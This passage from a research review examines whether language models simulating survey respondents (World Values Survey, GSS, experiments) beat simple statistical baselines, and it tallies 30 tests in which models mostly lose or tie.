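- **Model worse:** the strongest baseline was more accurate.
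- **Tie:** the difference is small or uncertain, or the winner changes from one survey to another.
- **Gain shrinks:** the model wins, but by clearly less than its headline lead over a weaker reference.
- **Gain survives:** the model wins clearly.

### Individuals against regressions and similar people

In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 World Values Survey respondents, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. Each prompt listed one person's characteristics, including income, health, country and attitudes such as perceived freedom. A linear regression, fitted on a random 80% of the people and tested on the rest, missed by 1.37 points on average. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B each missed by 1.57, and Gemma 3 27B by 1.80.

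The published version, *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025), acknowledges that the regression learned from people's life-satisfaction answers and the models did not. Neither version's main comparison includes a constant guess. If the answers had a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, always guessing the middle would miss by about 0.8 × 2.2 = 1.76 points on average. The two best models' predictions would then contain some information about individuals, while Gemma's would be no more accurate than a constant guess.

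The random split also doesn't test the models against the regression on new countries, because the regression was fitted on data from every country. After adjusting for personal characteristics, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, depending on the country. In the models' predictions, most countries were within 0.5 points of the United States. A regression fitted without a very dissatisfied country such as Ethiopia might also predict life satisfaction there poorly, so the models' disadvantage could be smaller for that country. Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions for sub-Saharan Africa moved closer to the survey when the prompt said that life satisfaction is typically lower there, which is equivalent to one row of a stereotype table.

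Sinacola, Pachot and Petit (2025), in *LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias*, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 384 respondents' answers to 30 yes/no questions from the same survey. Both models were right 71% of the time. Random forests scored 71.6% after training on 1% of the survey, or roughly 900 people, and 74.9% after training on 95% of it. The paper doesn't include the accuracy of always guessing the majority answer, so we can't tell how much of the 71% depended on knowing anything about the respondents.

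The lack of a majority-answer baseline also weakens the paper's findings about bias. Smaller models averaged 67.6% accuracy for Europeans and 54% for people in the Middle East. But if people in one region are more evenly split on these questions, any predictor will be less accurate there. Scoring each region's majority answer would show how much of the gap comes from the models.

Wang reports a baseline for individuals as well as countries. A regression on age, gender, education, income and left-right position had a median within-country correlation of 0.210 with people's answers, compared with an average of 0.027 for Qwen's predictions. Wang fitted and scored the regression on the same people, which inflates its correlation, but probably only slightly. With around 20,000 respondents, five irrelevant variables would produce a correlation of only about 0.016 by chance.

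*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 language models with a copula, a statistical model that reproduces each question's answer distribution and the correlations between questions. The test scored how closely a simulated sample resembled real respondents. A copula fitted to 163 people scored 0.824 when simulating 100 others, and the best language model scored 0.814 from demographic profiles alone. The real answers of those 100 people scored 0.886. The copula's lead grew to 0.08 as the number of simulated respondents increased, so the near-tie depends on the small sample.

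*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) has the fullest set of baselines. They turned World Values Survey answers into statements. For each of 800 people, they gave a model 200 statements that the person had endorsed and asked it to predict that person's other answers. The accuracies below are averages over a coarse and a fine version of the answer options.

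| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, not fine-tuned | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o | 49.5% |
| Single most similar person among 1,600 | 56.6% |
| Majority answer | 56.8% |
| Majority of the most similar people among 1,600 | 62.4% |
| Majority of the most similar people among about 92,000 | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 67.7% |

Copying one similar person's answer did no better than predicting the majority answer, but combining several similar people's answers did much better, as the earlier analysis of neighbours suggests. Fine-tuning improved Llama by 21.5 points, but the fine-tuned model beat the best baseline by only 1.1 points.

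Jiang and colleagues consider the version with 1,600 people the fairer comparison, where the lead is 5.3 points. However, they drew the model's training examples separately for each question, so the model saw many more than 1,600 people in total. They also don't report a regression on the same 200 answers, which could plausibly close a gap of one point. The ten prompted models did worse, and on the coarse answer options they all scored below the majority answer's 65.0%, even with 200 of the person's own answers in the prompt.

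### Groups: methods compared mainly with other language models

Da Silva and colleagues tested a baseline that ignores demographics and predicts the survey's overall answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.848 and 0.915, depending on the question. Language models beat it in only 7 of 164 comparisons. When the researchers recalculated the baseline within subgroups, models beat it in 157 of 4,440 comparisons. On a separate score for the structure of the answers, where the baseline gets zero by design, models scored above zero in 134 of the 164 comparisons. Their predictions therefore often contained some information about groups, despite their lower accuracy.

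Most papers that propose a new method don't run this test. The paper on Distribution Shift Alignment, a fine-tuning method by Huang and colleagues, is a partial exception. The method first trains a model on the answer distributions in a small sample, then teaches it that changing one attribute, such as moving from a rural to an urban area, should shift the answers by about the same amount whatever the person's other attributes. As described earlier, its predictions were more accurate than the sample it was trained on.

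That comparison does not show whether the language model was necessary. A sample's raw figures are noisy for small subgroups, and the second training stage reduces the noise by pooling evidence across subgroups. A regression with one effect for each attribute would be the natural baseline to add, because it makes the same assumption and pools in a similar way.

Huang and colleagues report no population average for new countries. Their method's EMD on those countries was between 0.062 and 0.067, which is 0.005 to 0.009 lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning.

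Lee and colleagues tested whether detailed personas help. They had a language model write each persona from one person's film reviews, shopping history or answers to another survey, then prompted the model to answer as that person. The personas rarely beat a prompt that named one attribute, such as sex. On the General Social Survey, the one-attribute prompt had an error (total variation distance) of 0.151, compared with 0.163 for personas from shopping histories and 0.169 for those from film reviews. The personas did poorly partly because the model often guessed people's demographics wrongly and put their personas in the wrong groups. Using the true demographics reduced the error for one set of personas from 0.184 to 0.159.

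Personas written from 80% of the survey's own questions did better, beating the one-attribute prompt on the remaining questions in all three random splits, by 0.008 to 0.020. These personas draw on the group's answers to related questions, but they weren't compared with a baseline that directly copies the group's answers to the most similar question. We therefore don't know whether turning the answers into personas added anything.

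Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Cao, Liu and colleagues who simulated whole countries, present a method called PARADE in *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*. PARADE trains a small add-on to the language model for each attribute value, such as "female" or a particular age band, and combines the relevant add-ons to simulate a combination that was missing from training. On unseen combinations in the World Values Survey, PARADE with Llama 3.1 8B had an EMD of 0.169, compared with 0.251 for the best of six rival methods, all of which are language models.

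Predicting the majority answer might have come close to PARADE's accuracy. PARADE was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 47.2% for a single add-on trained on everyone's answers. The single add-on had an EMD of 0.303 and a mean absolute error of 0.309. These two measures are equal when a model gives everyone the same answer, so the add-on may have predicted nearly the same answer for everyone on each question.

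Cao, Pan and colleagues tested a version of PARADE without its demographic parts, using another model, Ministral 3 8B, and accuracy fell from 47.7% to 27.0%. The drop does not show how much demographics contribute, because only the demographic parts had trained on real answers. The shared part had trained on randomly chosen answers to learn the response format. Removing the demographic parts therefore also removed what the model had learned about the usual answer to each question. Comparing the full model with a population-average baseline would separate the effect of demographics from the effect of knowing the usual answers.

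*Beyond Demographics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) added several reasoning steps based on a theory of personality types. Its method predicted US respondents' answers with 34% to 47% accuracy, depending on the model. The only baseline without a language model is random selection, so the majority answer is missing here too. When predictions from GPT-4o were compared with the whole US sample, a prompt that named only the country did much better than the paper's method on EMD (0.021 versus 0.099, where lower is better) but worse on 1-JSD.

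### Experiments and partly completed surveys

For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million answers from 210 US experiments, fine-tuned models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. The best model's earth mover's distance (EMD, where lower is better) was 0.151, 26% lower than its 0.205 before fine-tuning. But a uniform guess scored 0.203, so the reported gain is in effect a gain over random guessing.

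To help GPT-4o, Kolluri and colleagues found the most similar question in the training data and put five people's answers to it in the prompt, which lowered GPT-4o's EMD from 0.174 to 0.161. They could also have used that question's full answer distribution as the prediction, which would have been a better baseline. Without this baseline, we can't tell how much the fine-tuned model adds to the answers it trained on.

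They also estimate that a fresh sample of people would score 0.125, which makes 0.151 look close to the best possible result. This limit seems much too high. The data contain about 335 participants per experimental condition, and for a sample of that size the expected error is at most

0.4 / √335 = 0.022.

The estimate of 0.125 would make sense only if the scored samples were far smaller. In another test, a fine-tuned model scored 0.063, beating the supposed limit of 0.090.

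That second test held out some conditions of familiar experiments, such as a new message shown to participants before the same question. Fine-tuning reduced the error by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063. The missing baseline copies the answers people gave under the other conditions. If a new message raises the average answer by 3 points on a 100-point scale without changing anything else, copying gives an EMD of 0.03. The model may therefore have learned the usual answers to each question rather than the effects of the messages.

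Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested what a model adds when a researcher already has some human answers. They estimated the average answer to two US opinion questions, one about living standards and one about the Supreme Court. Without correction, the models' averages were off by 20% to 63%. The researchers then multiplied the predictions by a weight between 0 and 1 and used 100 human answers to correct all the remaining average error. With a weight of 0, the estimate is the average of the 100 human answers. Choosing the weight that made the estimate most precise reduced the error to between 2% and 8%.

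Most of that improvement came from the human answers. Krsteski and colleagues report that, for the opinion questions, adding a model's predictions to 100 human answers helped as much as adding 1.0% to 5.6% more respondents, or about one to six people. When they gave the model's predictions full weight, the estimates became less precise than those from the 100 people alone.

### The results in one table

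The table lists groups and countries first, then individuals. Studies that tested both prompted and fine-tuned models appear under the type that did best against the baseline. Robbani's probe counts as fine-tuned because it was trained on survey answers. A dash means there is no baseline score to report.

| Study | Model | Held out | Strongest simple baseline | Model's score | Baseline's score | Outcome |
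|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups and countries** | | | | | | |
| Cao, Liu and colleagues | Fine-tuned | Eight African countries | Random-country control | 0.881 (1-JSD) | 0.826 | Gain shrinks |
| Huang and colleagues | Fine-tuned | Eight African countries | None | 0.062–0.067 (EMD) | – | No such baseline |
| Suh and colleagues | Fine-tuned | 23 US groups, new questions | None | 43.1% of gap closed | – | No such baseline |
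| Cao, Pan and colleagues | Fine-tuned | New combinations of attributes | None | 0.169 (EMD) | – | No such baseline |
| Robbani | Fine-tuned | US groups by age and party | Population average | 0.211 (EMD) | 0.133 | Model worse |
| Imam | Fine-tuned | New questions, mostly seen groups | Typical group departures | 0.0449 (TVD) | 0.0509 | Gain shrinks |
| Ma and colleagues | Fine-tuned | 65 new questions | None | 0.0309 (JSD) | – | No such baseline |
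| Huang and colleagues | Fine-tuned | Rest of the sample, known questions | The small sample | 0.103–0.113 (EMD) | 0.135 | Gain survives |
| Wang | Prompted | 30 European countries | Region and income | 0.180 (error) | 0.052 | Model worse |
| Chae and colleagues | Prompted | Six countries | Population average | 0.085 (JSD) | 0.032 (corrected) | Model worse |
| da Silva and colleagues | Prompted | Demographic groups | Survey average | Ahead in 7 of 164 | Not behind in the rest | Model worse |
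| Lee and colleagues | Prompted | US groups | None | 0.151 (TVD) | – | No such baseline |
| Hu and colleagues | Prompted | Groups in 20 datasets | None | 40.8 (score *S*) | – | No such baseline |
| Eriksson and colleagues | Prompted | 90 societies | None | 0.23–0.33 (correlation) | – | No such baseline |
| Bafna and colleagues | Prompted | 22 new questions | Most similar old question | 0.71 (rank correlation) | 0.22 | Gain survives |
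| Krsteski and colleagues | Prompted | Rest of two US samples | 100 human answers | Worth 101–106 answers | 100 answers | Gain shrinks |
| **Individuals** | | | | | | |
| Jiang and colleagues | Fine-tuned | 800 people | Most similar people | 67.7% | 66.6% | Gain shrinks |
| Kolluri and colleagues | Fine-tuned | People in 40 new experiments | None | 0.151 (EMD) | – | No such baseline |
| Ahn and colleagues | Fine-tuned | People in new studies | Question average | 71.4 | 73.3 | Model worse |
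| Ziaei | Fine-tuned | Six new questions | Majority answer | 57.9% | 52.6% | Tie |
| *When Synthetic Users Fail* | Prompted | People in the GSS and WVS | Regression; lookup table | 58.9%; 27.7% | 62.2%; 38.8% | Model worse |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Prompted | People in 64 countries | Linear regression | 1.57 points off | 1.37 points off | Model worse |
| Sinacola and colleagues | Prompted | 384 people | Random forest | 71% | 74.9% | Model worse |
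| Wang | Prompted | People in 30 countries | Five-variable regression | 0.027 (correlation) | 0.210 | Model worse |
| Ku and colleagues | Prompted | People in Taiwan | Random forest | 52.1% | 58.3% | Model worse |
| Fuentes-Jofre and Candia | Prompted | Chilean adults | Popularity and demographics | 61.4% | 68.7% | Model worse |
| Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl | Prompted | Hidden answers in two surveys | Most similar known answer | Ahead on one survey | Level or ahead on the other | Tie |
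| *Plausible but Not Valid* | Prompted | 100 people | Copula | 0.814 | 0.824 | Tie |
| Taday Morocho and colleagues | Prompted | Americans | None | 39.8% | – | No such baseline |
| Liu and colleagues | Prompted | US respondents | None | 34–47% | – | No such baseline |

Some labels required judgement. The first row uses the random-country control because the published population average looks wrong. For Ziaei, the table uses the overall majority answer because the more accurate rule for each country used even more of the withheld information. Tulu's lead over the overall majority answer was within the uncertainty.

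| Type of test | No such baseline | Model worse | Tie | Gain shrinks | Gain survives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, groups | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Prompted, individuals | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Fine-tuned, groups | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Fine-tuned, individuals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 10 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 30 |

In the 20 tests with a simple baseline, the model did worse than the baseline in 11, tied with it in three and did better in six. Prompted models did worse in nine of their 13 tests, and fine-tuned models did worse in two of their seven. These counts describe the studies reviewed and are not a rate for the whole field.

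Only the first five rows of the table describe tests of fine-tuned models on groups, countries or combinations missing from training. None of these tests shows a model beating a reliable population average. Three have no reported simple baseline, the average in Cao, Liu and colleagues' paper may be unreliable, and Robbani's probe did worse than the average.

### What could bias the counts

The reason for running a baseline probably affects the result. Several of the papers in which models lost were written to criticise simulated respondents, as titles such as *When Synthetic Users Fail* suggest. Researchers writing such a paper have a reason to include a strong baseline and choose tests that are hard for models. Those who propose a new method have more reason to compare it with other language models, and may leave out a baseline that does well. Ten of the 30 tests had no baseline. Depending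 on how many of those ten models would have won, they would be ahead in between six and 16 of the 30.

Two thirds of the studies reviewed here report baselines, but the share in the whole field is probably lower, because a review about baselines tends to include papers that report them. Ahn and colleagues could directly compare six papers and found that none reported the question average. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl also describe comparisons with simple similarity rules as rare.

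Many of the models are small or old. Robbani used a model from 2023, and Wang's main results come from one with 7 billion parameters. Pataranutaporn et al. and Sinacola et al. used models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may do better, but few studies have compared them with a baseline. Imam's comparison with Claude Opus 5.5, for example, does not include the national figure's error on the same cells. In Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl's tests, recent models such as GPT 5.6 Luna did not consistently beat the similarity rule.

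These tests may also underestimate what models can do, because most tests of individuals gave the model only a demographic profile. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) compared such profiles with prompts containing about 175 of each person's other survey answers. With demographics alone, the model's answers drifted towards the population average. The longer prompts brought the distribution of its answers closer to that of the real answers. Longer prompts are not always enough, as Jiang and colleagues found with ten prompted models.

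The differences in information discussed earlier partly explain the prompted models' poor record. In all nine tests they lost, the baseline used human answers to the test questions, which most of the models did not have. Any survey results in the models' pretraining data would have reduced this disadvantage.

Both of the clear wins are over weak baselines, which exaggerate a model's advantage. Against a better similarity measure for Bafna and colleagues' questions, or a simple regression on Huang and colleagues' sample, the model's lead might shrink or disappear.

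The 30 tests are also not independent. At least twelve use the World Values Survey, and two of the five tests on missing groups use the same eight African countries. If something about the World Values Survey makes its averages unusually hard or easy to beat, the same error would appear in many rows.
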